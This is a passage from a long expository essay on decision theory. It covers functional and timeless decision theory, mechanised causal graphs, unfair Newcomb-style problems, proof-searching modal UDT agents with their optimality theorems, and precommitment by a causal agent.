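Yudkowsky and Soares keep the extra node in functional decision theory (FDT), their successor to TDT, and name the relation that its arrows represent. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, so someone who sees one answer can infer the other. This inference does not require the calculators to have a common cause. It would still hold if humans had built one and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently had built the other.

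Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her writing depends on its output both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but the Tokyo one would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

FDT's formula closely resembles the causal one:

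CDT(P, G, x) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E(V | do(F<sub>x</sub> = a))

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is her diagram, x is what she has observed and V is the value of the outcome. "Argmax" picks the option a with the highest expected value. F<sub>x</sub> is the node for FDT's own output on inputs P, G and x. This self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a node for the output without knowing what that output is.

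Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formula to Fiona, who faces a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Setting her function's output to "one box" makes box B 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely, so she takes one box. Becoming almost certain that the box is full doesn't change her choice, because she evaluates taking both by imagining that her function has that output, and in that case the box would probably be empty.

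The formulas also treat observations differently. A causal agent updates her probabilities on what she sees, while Fiona changes which node she intervenes on. This matters if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only if it expects her to take just that box when she sees it full. Causal and evidential agents who see the million take both boxes. Fiona considers what her function might output on seeing a full box. If it outputs "one box", she has a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of finding box B empty and taking $1,000, for an expected value of $990,010. If it outputs "both boxes", she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. She therefore takes only box B even when she can see the million in it.

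To show how much depends on the diagram, Yudkowsky and Soares turn Newcomb's problem into the smoking version of the gum problem just by renaming variables. The prediction becomes cancer, taking both boxes becomes smoking, and every probability stays the same. The evidential agent can reuse her probabilities and the causal agent can reuse his diagram, so each treats the two problems alike. Fiona needs a new diagram, because an arrow runs from her function to the prediction but none runs from her function to cancer. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the other.

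They also consider the smoking problem "badly confused", because evidential agents would not smoke and so would not produce the correlation it assumes. They use a blackmail case as a cleaner test. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, since paying is proof that the house is sound. In Fiona's diagram, her function affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is p, being someone who pays costs an extra $1,000(1 − p) on average and saves nothing, so Fiona refuses.

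### Graphs with a node for every rule

*Functional Decision Theory* uses a different kind of model for each of the three theories. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the theories as different questions about similar graphs. A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its other causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule.

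In a diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to the act and to the mechanism behind the prediction, and from that mechanism to the prediction. The act and the prediction determine the payoff. An evidential agent conditions on her act. The act is evidence about her rule, which is evidence about the prediction, so she takes one box. A causal agent intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act. The act is then no longer evidence about the prediction, so he takes both boxes. A functional agent intervenes on the rule, which affects both the act and the prediction, so she takes one box.

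MacDermott and colleagues then distinguish two ways of understanding an intervention on a rule. Suppose two agents with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma, a choice like that of Carlsmith's two copies, where sending the money is cooperating and taking it is defecting. A physical intervention changes how the code turns into a rule in one agent and leaves her twin alone. A logical intervention changes what the code produces wherever it runs, so it changes the twin too. They also call a theory updateless if it evaluates whole rules without conditioning on what the agent has seen. Combining these choices gives six theories:

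| Theory | Operation on the graph | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act and observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the act, condition on observations | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, but with logical links | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
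| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule physically | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule logically | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box even though its diagram has no node for an abstract computation. It treats the decision rule as a physical state that exists before the forecast and helps cause it. This resembles reading a decision-type as a disposition, which the player's deliberation at 8am is too late to shape. The logical reading also covers the twins, where neither twin's physical rule causes the other's.

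### Whether the graphs show the whole loop

Determinative symmetry needs a loop in which the agent's decision-type influences the predictor and her knowledge of this influence helps determine her decision. The mechanised graph for Newcomb's problem shows the influence on the predictor with an arrow from her rule to the prediction's mechanism. It has no arrow back to represent her knowledge, and adding one would create a cycle, which these graphs do not allow.

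MacDermott and colleagues have another reason to avoid cycles. With transparent boxes, a player might take one box if she sees that the million is missing and both boxes if she sees that it is there. If the predictor fills the box whenever it expects her to take one box, its prediction is always wrong. They therefore make predictions depend on the agent's rule for responding to what she sees, rather than on the act itself.

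The second half of the loop can be drawn without a cycle, because the player knows how the predictor works but not what it has forecast. An arrow can run from the predictor's method to her beliefs. Her beliefs help determine which computation she runs, and the output of that computation influences the forecast. FDT's formula captures the step from beliefs to computation without an arrow. The node F<sub>x</sub> is the output of FDT given inputs P and G, so an agent with different beliefs about the predictor would intervene on a different node. The formula does not represent how those beliefs came to be accurate.

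Sjölander's 2026 model represents beliefs explicitly, with one node for the decision theory an agent follows and another for her subjective model of the world. Both have arrows to her act. He considers the decision-rule node of MacDermott and colleagues similar in spirit to his decision-theory node, but objects that they do not support it with structural equations and do not formally separate what an agent expects from what is true. The second objection matters more here because the loop depends on accurate belief.

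Sjölander assumes that the beliefs the agent needs are correct, rather than drawing an arrow from reality to those beliefs. He sees a "touch of circularity" in this for evidential agents, because their acts depend on their beliefs about how people who choose each act tend to fare, and those tendencies depend partly on how people choose. He replies that the belief comes first and causes the act, and the facts may then turn out to match the belief. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the arrows represent how beliefs shape the act and how the agent's theory shapes the forecast.

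Sjölander's node represents a whole decision theory, not a decision-type, so a predictor in his model could treat two theories differently even if both recommend taking one box. He excludes this by assuming that theories that always lead to the same act also lead to the same chance of each forecast. This is close to Yudkowsky's condition that the problem be decision-determined. He then compares the average payoffs if everyone followed CDT or everyone followed EDT. CDT does better if switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the usual prizes this ratio is 0.001, which is also the difference between r and s at which Gloria is indifferent.

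### If this function returned something else

All these procedures require the agent to consider what would happen if a function had an output that it does not have. Philosophers call claims about such impossible cases counterpossibles, and have no agreed method for evaluating them. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that some counterpossibles still seem clearly true. For example, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That claim would seem true even if someone proved that some of these problems are hard to solve.

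Yudkowsky and Soares show that an agent can't solve the problem by asking, "What if I used a different function?", even though this question involves no contradiction. The predictor forecasts the output of the function she really uses. If she imagines using another function while the forecast stays the same, she loses the link between the function and the forecast. To keep it, she must imagine that everyone who models her real function gets a different result, which brings back the original question.

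They consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason about whether an unproved conjecture is false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a forecast of her choice would differ if her function had a different output. People already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them, which shows that useful habits of reasoning exist, but not that a precise theory underlies them. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein themselves doubt whether a satisfactory method exists, or whether questions about what else would change are even meaningful.

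Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the general problem by supplying the diagram in advance. A causal agent also starts with a diagram, but it can test much of it. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment in which an outsider assigns acts at random to similar agents, in a way that no predictor could foresee, and records the results. Nobody knows how to run such an experiment on a logical link, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's "epistemic problem". They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute, since it needs only observed correlations. It seems to differ from FDT only on disputed cases such as the smoking problem, which matter to anyone who wants to take one box and chew the gum.

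CDT also has difficulties here. Soares and Fallenstein note that its diagram needs a single node for the agent's act, although a detailed description of a machine would contain only transistors. If some choices require more computation and might make the machine overheat, a diagram without the transistors could omit a real effect of choosing. A diagram for FDT must simplify the world in the same way and also identify the algorithms that physical processes carry out.

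### When two processes run the same function

Picking out those algorithms requires knowing when two processes run the same one. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise her own algorithm if someone had written it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it. They also imagine an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite the rest of the time. The agent's choice clearly affects him, but he is not running her algorithm. Other opponents might act on a rough model of her that doesn't refer to her algorithm, and no rule determines how far a change in her output should affect them.

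A definition of "the same function" should require two processes to agree across many possible inputs, and for some reason other than chance. If it required the same steps, Gauss's shortcut would not count as the same function as adding the numbers one by one, and a predictor who uses shortcuts would have no link to the player. If it required only the same output on one occasion, it would include unrelated processes that happen to agree, like the two pink calculators. The definition would still need to specify which inputs matter and how closely the processes must agree.

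Yudkowsky himself relies on a loose notion of sameness. In the gum problem, Mary works out whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman works out whether Norman should. These are different questions, but Yudkowsky treats them as one computation because both become "Should I chew gum?" when "I" replaces the name. He says they are the same at the appropriate level of abstraction, but gives no general rule for finding that level.

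When it is unclear which computation the predictor runs, he suggests adding a variable for it. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability w that the predictor tracks her computation with 99% accuracy, and that otherwise it uses something like a gene test, whose result does not depend on her decision. Taking one box then gains her an average of 980,000w − 1,000 dollars more than taking both, so she should take one box if w is greater than 1/980. This works if there is a fact about what the predictor runs and the player merely does not know it, but not if the answer depends on how someone chooses to describe the predictor's workings, because then there is no fact to which she could assign a probability.

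## Why the decision-type maximiser gets the highest payoff, and where the proof stops

An agent who follows TDT or FDT needs a diagram to work out what each possible output of her deliberation would lead to. Gloria doesn't, because Yudkowsky assumes that she already knows which lottery goes with each decision-type. Nearly all of the difficulty is in that assumption, and once it is granted, the proof that no other agent has a higher expected payoff takes only a few lines.

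### The argument and its premises

Every decision-determined problem has a function f that assigns a lottery f(t) to each decision-type t. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one possible result.) The function is the same for every agent. Let U(f(t)) be the expected utility of that lottery by Gloria's own utility function. The argument has four steps:

1. Gloria knows f, so she can calculate U(f(t)) for every t and find a type t* that no other type beats.
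2. She makes the decision that goes with t*. This makes t* her type, so she faces the lottery f(t*).
3. Every other agent who faces the problem has some type t, and faces the lottery f(t).
4. Since U(f(t*)) ≥ U(f(t)) for every t, no agent faces a lottery that Gloria would prefer to her own.

Someone who takes only box B on a whim has the same chance of each payoff as Gloria, and Yudkowsky claims only that she "matches or systematically outperforms" everyone else. The word "systematically" excludes luck. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a two-boxer has a 10% chance of $1,001,000, which is more than Gloria can win. If one player of each type plays a single round, and the predictor's errors are independent, the two-boxer leaves with more money 19% of the time. Over a hundred rounds, the chance that the two-boxer comes out ahead is negligible. Yudkowsky compares such luck to winning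 a lottery, which somebody does every week, though the more a winner spends on further tickets, the more likely he is to lose money.

The argument assumes that a best type exists. This is always true with finitely many types, but in a game where players name a whole number and receive that many dollars, every type is worse than some other, so Gloria has no best type to choose. The argument also assumes that she can make whichever decision she picks out, and that the mechanism ignores everything else about her. The Alphabetical Box violates this last assumption, because Gloria would pick box A after comparing lotteries and the superintelligence would kill her daughter for picking it that way.

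The strongest premise is that Gloria knows f correctly and completely. If she believes that the predictor responds to her type, but it actually fills box B for everyone, she takes only box B and gets $1,000 less than the two-boxers. If every player so far has taken both boxes, she still needs to know what happens to one-boxers, which no record of past games contains. Yudkowsky accepts this restriction and regards Gloria as a special case that a general theory such as TDT should reproduce.

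The four steps hold for any function f, so they don't depend on prediction. With "act" in place of "type", they prove that no agent can get a higher payoff than a well-informed causal agent on an action-determined problem. The steps don't concern rationality either. Yudkowsky stresses that he has only shown how to construct Gloria, and a causal theorist can accept the whole argument while denying that she chooses well.

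### What the symmetry explains

Determinative symmetry also appears nowhere in the argument. Yet Yudkowsky uses it to explain Gloria's success, saying that she receives the highest payoff because everything her decision-type influences also influences her decision-type.

Symmetry does not guarantee success. Suppose a player works out both lotteries as carefully as Gloria does but then picks the worse one by mistake. Everything she believes her choice determines has helped determine it, but she has still chosen badly. A player can also consider every effect but give one the wrong weight. When the predictor is 90% accurate, the link between a player's type and box B is worth $800,000. A player who counts this link at a thousandth of its value adds only $800 to the case for one box, which is less than the $1,000 in box A, so she takes both. She has still taken the link into account, because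 she would have chosen one box if it had been worth twice as much. To do as well as Gloria, an agent must also weigh the effects correctly and choose the best option.

Symmetry is also not necessary in any single case. An agent who always chooses the alphabetically first option will take one box if the options are "one box" and "two boxes". She then faces the same lottery as Gloria, without having considered the predictor. If somebody relabels the options "both boxes" and "one box", she takes both. Yudkowsky remarks that such agents do well only on problems carefully designed to favour them. Gloria also does well on those problems, as long as the payoff depends on the decision and not on how the agent reached it.

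The symmetry explains how a well-informed agent can fail systematically. Consider two versions of Newcomb's problem, one where the predictor is right 90% of the time and one where it is right only 10% of the time. The one-boxer is the best type in the first version, and the two-boxer is the best type in the second. The versions differ only in the link between the player's type and the contents of the box, so an agent who ignores this link makes the same choice in both and can be right in only one. If she always takes both boxes, she earns $799,000 less on average than the best type when the predictor is usually right. If she always takes one, she earns $801,000 less on average when it is usually wrong.

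The same construction works for any effect that an agent never takes into account. If two problems differ only in that effect and have different best types, she must fail at least one of them. An agent who does best across a wide class of problems therefore has to respond to every effect that can change which type is best. An agent who considers all these effects can still choose wrongly, but Yudkowsky's causal agent always ignores the same one, so she will choose wrongly whenever it is large enough to change which type is best.

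### A fair problem for every theory to fail

Gloria needs to know f, not just the mechanism. Someone can know all the rules of chess and still have to work out the best move. Similarly, f has to be worked out from the mechanism, which can be impossible when the mechanism includes the agent's own reasoning.

In 2012 the LessWrong user drnickbone described two problems of this kind in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. The post defines a problem as fair if the reward depends only on what the agent chooses in that problem, not on her method or her choices elsewhere.

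In one of the two problems, a truthful predictor tells the player that it has already simulated the same problem with a TDT agent as the player. It put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if she took both. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. (The simulation need not contain further simulations, since it can stop once the agent has chosen, before she opens anything.)

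A player who follows TDT reasons that her decision and the simulated one are outputs of the same computation. She gets $1,000 if that output is "both boxes" and $1,000,000 if it is "only box B", so she takes only box B. A causal or evidential agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If box A held just under $1,000,000, these agents would win almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

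The contents of box B are the same whoever plays, so a function f maps each decision to a payoff, with $1,000,000 for taking box B alone and $1,001,000 for taking both. Gloria takes both boxes, provided she is not the simulated agent. Yudkowsky intended TDT to reproduce her decision on every decision-determined problem that the agent fully understands, but it does not do so here.

In the other problem, the player may take exactly one of ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box she was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there was a tie. At least one box must have a 10% or lower chance of being taken, so the TDT agent cannot win more than 10% of the time. Her best policy is to give every box an equal chance. The predictor then has a ten-way tie and puts the money in box 1, where any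 other agent who works this out is certain to be able to collect it. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to 0.1%.

The recipe does not depend on anything peculiar to TDT. Let T be any decision theory that gives definite answers, and consider a problem with two buttons. The mechanism works out which button T would recommend in this very problem. It pays $100 to anyone who presses the other button and nothing to anyone who presses the one T recommends:

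| | T recommends left | T recommends right |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | $0 | $100 |
| Press right | $100 | $0 |

For any given T, only one of these columns describes the real problem. Agents who press the same button always receive the same amount, so the problem is fair. T's followers get nothing, while an agent who follows no theory and presses the other button gets $100. If T's followers choose at random, the mechanism can use the ten-box rule and pay for the button they press less often, or for the left button if they press both equally often. T's followers then win at most half the time, while others can win every time. So for every decision theory, there is a fair problem on which the theory fails and a very simple agent succeeds.

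Now suppose that T is Gloria's own procedure. If she presses left, f pays $100 for right. She knows f, so she presses right. But if she presses right, f pays $100 for left, so she presses left. Neither choice fits the description of Gloria as someone who knows f and picks the type that pays best. Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can outperform her is vacuously true in this case, because no such agent can exist.

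Giving Gloria more knowledge doesn't help. She could be built as a long table that lists problems beside their best decisions, with a default choice for any problem not listed. The table would not include the two-button problem built on that table. Adding this problem with the right answer would produce a different table, which would be missing the two-button problem built on the new table.

Gloria does have a consistent choice in the simulation problem, which is to take both boxes. Suppose the predictor simulates her procedure instead of TDT. If she took only box B, it would be full for every player, and f would assign $1,001,000 to taking both boxes, so she would take both. She therefore cannot consistently take only box B. If she takes both, box B is empty for every player, and f assigns $1,000 to taking both boxes and nothing to taking only box B, so taking both is correct. She wins $1,000,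 whereas a TDT agent whom the predictor has simulated wins $1,000,000. No agent who faces Gloria's version of the problem does better than she does, as the four-step argument implies, but only because her procedure has left box B empty for everyone.

### Two ways to ask what would have happened

Readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* disagreed about whether its problems are fair. Some replied that TDT agents do not face the same problem as everyone else. A causal agent knows that she is not in the simulation, but a TDT agent cannot rule it out. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the theory she follows, not because of anything she decides. Others agreed that something about the problems was unfair but pointed out that Yudkowsky's definition does not exclude them.

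One commenter passed on a version from a follow-up post that treats the theories alike. The predictor tosses a fair coin, then simulates a causal agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. It fills box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. The causal agent takes both boxes and the TDT agent takes one, so the box is full half the time. A real TDT player averages $500,000 and a real causal player averages $501,000. But if TDT recommended both boxes, box B would always be empty and each player would get $1,000. If CDT recommended one box, it would always be full and each would get $1,000,000. The causal player does better because she benefits from the TDT agent taking one box, while the TDT player is hurt by the causal agent taking both. The most a TDT agent can average is therefore less than the causal agent gets.

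These cases separate two questions that have the same answer in Newcomb's problem. The first is what would have happened if someone who takes both boxes had played in the TDT agent's place. In the simulation problem, that person would have found the box full and won $1,001,000. The second is what would have happened if TDT itself had recommended taking both boxes. The simulated agent would then have taken both too, and the player would have won $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts whoever is playing, so changing the player has the same effect on the box as changing her theory's output.

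The function f is about what happens when the player changes, whereas TDT is about changing the output. By its own standard, TDT makes no mistake in the simulation problem. Similarly, T's followers in the two-button problem would have received nothing whichever button T recommended, so in one sense they did as well as they could. But Yudkowsky's claim about Gloria compares her with other agents, so what matters is what those agents would have won.

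One could save the claim by narrowing the definition of a fair problem to exclude any mechanism that contains a copy of a player's procedure. This would require a test for whether two processes run the same procedure, and neither Yudkowsky nor his successors have supplied one.

Another proposal is to change the agents. Suppose Alice and Bob are two TDT programs that differ only in a comment giving the program's name. If the predictor announces that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he is not in the simulation and safely take both boxes. But the predictor could have simulated Bob instead, so every variant still has a problem on which it does worse than the rest. Another worry is that variants which treat each other as strangers would stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. A reply in the same discussion is that Alice and Bob are in symmetric positions there, each facing a program that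 differs from itself only in a comment, so they can still recognise that they will choose alike.

### Agents that search for proofs

An agent who is not given f has to work out parts of it. If she does this by looking for proofs, logicians can say exactly what it involves. They use provability logic to study what theories of arithmetic can express about what they themselves prove, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Löb's theorem of 1953 inspired the field.

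The logic adds one symbol, □, to ordinary propositional logic. □φ means that φ is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ unless PA is inconsistent.

In this setting, the agent and the problem are like computer programs that refer to each other. The problem may run the agent to find out what it does. If the agent also ran the problem, neither would ever finish, but the agent can look for proofs about the problem instead. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such circular definitions have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, so the agent's action and payoff are always determined.

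The best-studied agent of this kind is modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory, which is a close relative of TDT. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it goes through its available acts in a fixed order and checks whether PA proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome". It takes the first act for which there is such a proof. If no act provably leads to the best outcome, it moves on to the next best, and so on down the list. If it finds no proof at all, it takes a default act. (The agent is an idealisation, since no real program can always tell that a proof does not exist.)

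Suppose modal UDT plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor that runs the agent's program and never errs. Modal UDT first looks for an act that provably brings $1,001,000. There is none, because if it found such a proof, it would take the act and, since PA proves only truths, receive that amount, which is impossible with this predictor. It then looks for an act that provably brings $1,000,000. PA proves that if the agent takes only box B, the predictor's run of the program does too and the box is full, so the agent takes only box B.

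This procedure's weak point is how it uses "if". In logic, "if I take this act, I get this outcome" is true whenever the agent does not take the act, whatever the outcome. An agent that could prove that it would not take only box B could therefore also prove "if I take only box B, I get nothing", which would be a reason to take both boxes.

One safeguard is nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. If the axioms are true, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make the proof's conclusion false. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen shows that this safeguard is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs.

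### One added axiom for each problem

To state a theorem about such agents, one needs a formal version of "fair". Let a and b be the acts of two agents, and let P(a) and P(b) be the outcomes they receive on problem P. The problem is extensional if

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

which means that agents who act alike receive the same outcome. It is provably extensional if provability logic can prove this formula. Any problem that merely runs the agent, without asking what anyone can prove about it, meets the condition. So does the two-button problem when T is itself a proof-searching agent, since what T recommends is then a fixed fact that has nothing to do with who is playing.

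Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, proved that for every provably extensional problem there is some true sentence φ that lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent can get. The agent does this by searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.

The proof resembles the argument for Gloria. Because the problem is extensional, each act i leads to a definite outcome f(i). Let φ be the sentence that states the outcome of every act. From φ, the agent can prove which act leads to the best available outcome. It would fail to take that act only if it first found a proof that another act leads to a better outcome. It would then take the other act and, since all its axioms are true, receive an outcome that no agent can receive. So it stops at the best available outcome.

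In this form the theorem may seem too easy, since the extra axiom gives the agent f. The philosopher's stipulation that Gloria knows f has become an axiom that somebody must supply. In response to Fallenstein's result, Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proves in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. In this version, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory T on any provably extensional problem, provided that modal UDT's axioms are true and strong enough to prove which act T takes on the problem and what outcome T gets.

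Suppose that T takes act 3 and gets the second-best outcome. Modal UDT can prove both facts, and also that agents who act alike get the same outcome. It can therefore prove that if it takes act 3, it will get the second-best outcome. Its search will either reach this proof or stop earlier, at a proof that some act leads to an outcome at least as good. To match T, the agent needs only the part of f that concerns T's choice.

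A further simplification, by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, removes the need for a special axiom about each problem and each rival. The sentence ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, and ¬□□⊥ means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. Adding more boxes gives a series of ever stronger sentences, all of them true. Every variable-free sentence of provability logic can be proved or refuted by adding a strong enough member of this series to PA. One can therefore make modal UDT optimal on a given problem by going far enough along the series, without knowing anything about f. According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the theorem also seems to hold for agents that play chicken with the universe.

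This is consistent with drnickbone's result, because every fair problem can be solved with a strong enough axiom, but no single axiom is strong enough for all of them. If T in the two-button problem is modal UDT with PA alone, that agent presses the losing button. Modal UDT with a stronger axiom can prove which button the weaker agent presses, so it presses the other one and wins $100. This works because the winning button still depends on the weaker agent's choice. But the stronger agent fails on another two-button problem, in which T is the stronger agent itself.

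This weakens the claim that nobody can outperform Gloria. Yudkowsky describes her as a single agent whom nobody can beat on any decision-determined problem, but no such agent exists. It is still true that for each of these problems, there is an agent whom nobody can beat on it. That alone is trivial, because a program that always presses the winning button is unbeatable on one problem. Fallenstein's theorem is stronger because the same search procedure works on every provably extensional problem, and only its axioms have to change. Christiano's version also shows where modal UDT fails. If a rival beats it on a problem of this kind, modal UDT could not prove what the rival would do or receive. The rival either had information that modal UDT lacked or happened to press the right button.

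### When the predictor needs a proof

The theorem covers problems that run the agent. A predictor might instead try to prove what the agent will do, as a person might by reading a program's code and reasoning about it. Optimality then fails even in very simple cases.

Two problems each have the acts a and b and a good and a bad outcome. In problem A, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes a, and in problem B, if and only if PA proves that it takes b. An agent that always takes a wins problem A, and an agent that always takes b wins problem B. No agent that works by searching for proofs can win both, although it seems that an agent able to tell the problems apart should.

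The agent cannot win both problems because of Gödel's theorem. Suppose PA were inconsistent. It would then prove every statement, and all the agent's searches would succeed. Since the agent can tell the problems apart only by its searches, it would do the same thing in both. This argument can be carried out within PA. Now suppose the agent wins both problems. Then PA proves that the agent takes a in problem A and b in problem B, which are different actions. Combined with the earlier argument, this gives a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

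Problem A is not extensional. One agent takes a if PA is consistent and b if it is not. It does in fact take a, but PA cannot prove this, so it gets the bad outcome. Another agent always takes a, and gets the good outcome for the same act. The predictor only tries to foresee the act, but its method works for some ways of reaching the act and not for others. Yudkowsky excludes such cases by assuming that Newcomb's predictor is equally reliable however people decide. The counterexample therefore leaves his argument about Gloria intact, but shows how much the argument depends on that assumption. Any predictor with limited powers will find some agents easier to read than others, as the driver in the desert does with travellers who blush.

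Proof-searching agents can also do badly on a single problem of this type. Suppose that act 2 always brings a middling outcome. Act 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent will not take act 1, in which case it brings the worst. An agent that simply takes act 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT, which searches for proofs in PA, takes act 2. PA proves that if this agent takes act 1, it gets the worst outcome, but this is true only because the agent never takes act 1. The penalty does not apply, since PA cannot prove that the agent will avoid act 1.

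This agent has no false beliefs about its options and uses everything it can prove about them, yet a thoughtless agent does better. Gloria's knowledge of f must therefore be more than a set of true statements about what follows if she makes each decision, because every such statement about a decision she is not going to make is true, whatever outcome it names.

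## Why a causal agent that plans ahead adopts the same rule

Gloria compares decision-types at the moment of choice, which a causal agent refuses to do. But a causal agent who thinks about Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes its forecast can reach Gloria's answer by her own causal standards.

### Two kinds of consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if her preferences about a given choice stay the same over time unless she learns something relevant or her goals change. She is dynamically inconsistent if, for example, she pays a dollar to flip a switch and then pays another dollar to flip it back without having learned anything new.

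Yudkowsky, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, describes a causal agent who behaves much like this. The predictor will visit at 7:30am and the agent will choose at 8am. At 7am she pays $100 for an assistant to stand beside her and threaten to shoot her unless she leaves box A behind. This is an excellent investment by causal standards, because the threat will make her take only box B, and the predictor will foresee this and fill it. At 8am somebody unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100. Nothing she does now can affect box B, and without the assistant she can also take the $1,000 in box A. She therefore accepts, even if she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty. If it did, she ends up with $800, $200 less than if she had never hired anyone. If she were someone who would keep the assistant, she would leave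 with $999,900.

The offer has to be a surprise, because if she had expected it, she would have hired an assistant who could not be bought off, or none at all. She therefore never knowingly chooses to lose $200. Ahmed has designed puzzles intended to show something more damaging. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains that the simplest argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that any support for this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate. If he is right, a causal theorist who relies on the principle has to explain why it should hold for single acts but not for sequences.

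An agent is reflectively consistent if she does not, by her own standards, prefer to run a different decision algorithm. The causal agent at 7am is reflectively inconsistent, because she wants her 8am self to stop following CDT. She hires the assistant only because she cannot rewrite her own algorithm. Yudkowsky infers that a dynamically inconsistent theory must also be reflectively inconsistent.

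Some theorists treat reflective consistency as a requirement of rationality. According to Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, a decision theory that recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent", and CDT fails this test on Newcomb's problem. But passing the test proves little, because, as Yudkowsky points out, a theory that always picks the alphabetically first option would also pick itself: "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal Decision Theory".

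### Reena's resolution

In his 2010 manuscript, Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent called Reena who can bind her future choices. Suppose she thinks about Newcomb's problem at 6am. At 7am, a predictor that is right 90% of the time will examine her and predict her choice.

1. She treats changing her algorithm as an act, and asks what it would cause.
2. It would affect what she does at 8am. It would also affect what the predictor finds at 7am, and so whether it fills box B.
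3. If she binds herself to take only box B, she can expect $900,000 on average. If she binds herself to take both boxes, or leaves her algorithm alone, she can expect $101,000.
4. She therefore binds herself to take only box B, and would pay up to $799,000 to be able to.

These are the same two averages that Gloria compares at 8am. Reena gets them from CDT, without assuming that what she does at 8am affects the box. Both her later choice and the forecast are effects of what she does at 6am, so she counts everything that her decision-type will determine. For her, the problem is action-determined, because by 7am she has already done what the predictor responds to.

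Reena doesn't need to know which problems she will face, because she can make one general resolution to do whatever Gloria would do. In every decision-determined problem, resolving to be a certain type gets Reena the lottery that goes with that type, and Gloria picks the type with the best lottery. The general resolution therefore covers all of these problems, as long as Reena makes it early enough to affect everything that depends on her type. It replaces the separate resolutions she could otherwise make, such as to take one box when the predictor is 90% accurate, to take both when it is 50.01% accurate, and to eat vanilla ice cream in Newcomb's Soda.

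The resolution has to hold at 8am, when CDT will give her a reason to abandon it. If there is a probability h that it holds, and the predictor foresees whether it will with 90% accuracy, it brings her

101,000 + 799,000h

dollars on average. Even a resolution that she keeps only half the time is worth $399,500. One that she is certain to abandon is worth nothing, because the predictor will usually foresee that too.

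Reena would not always copy Gloria. If she knew she would face the Alphabetical Box, she would bind herself to choose alphabetically on that one occasion, which Gloria would not do. An agent who can plan ahead has a reason to adopt whatever way of thinking a problem rewards, regardless of its merits elsewhere.

### Paying not to know

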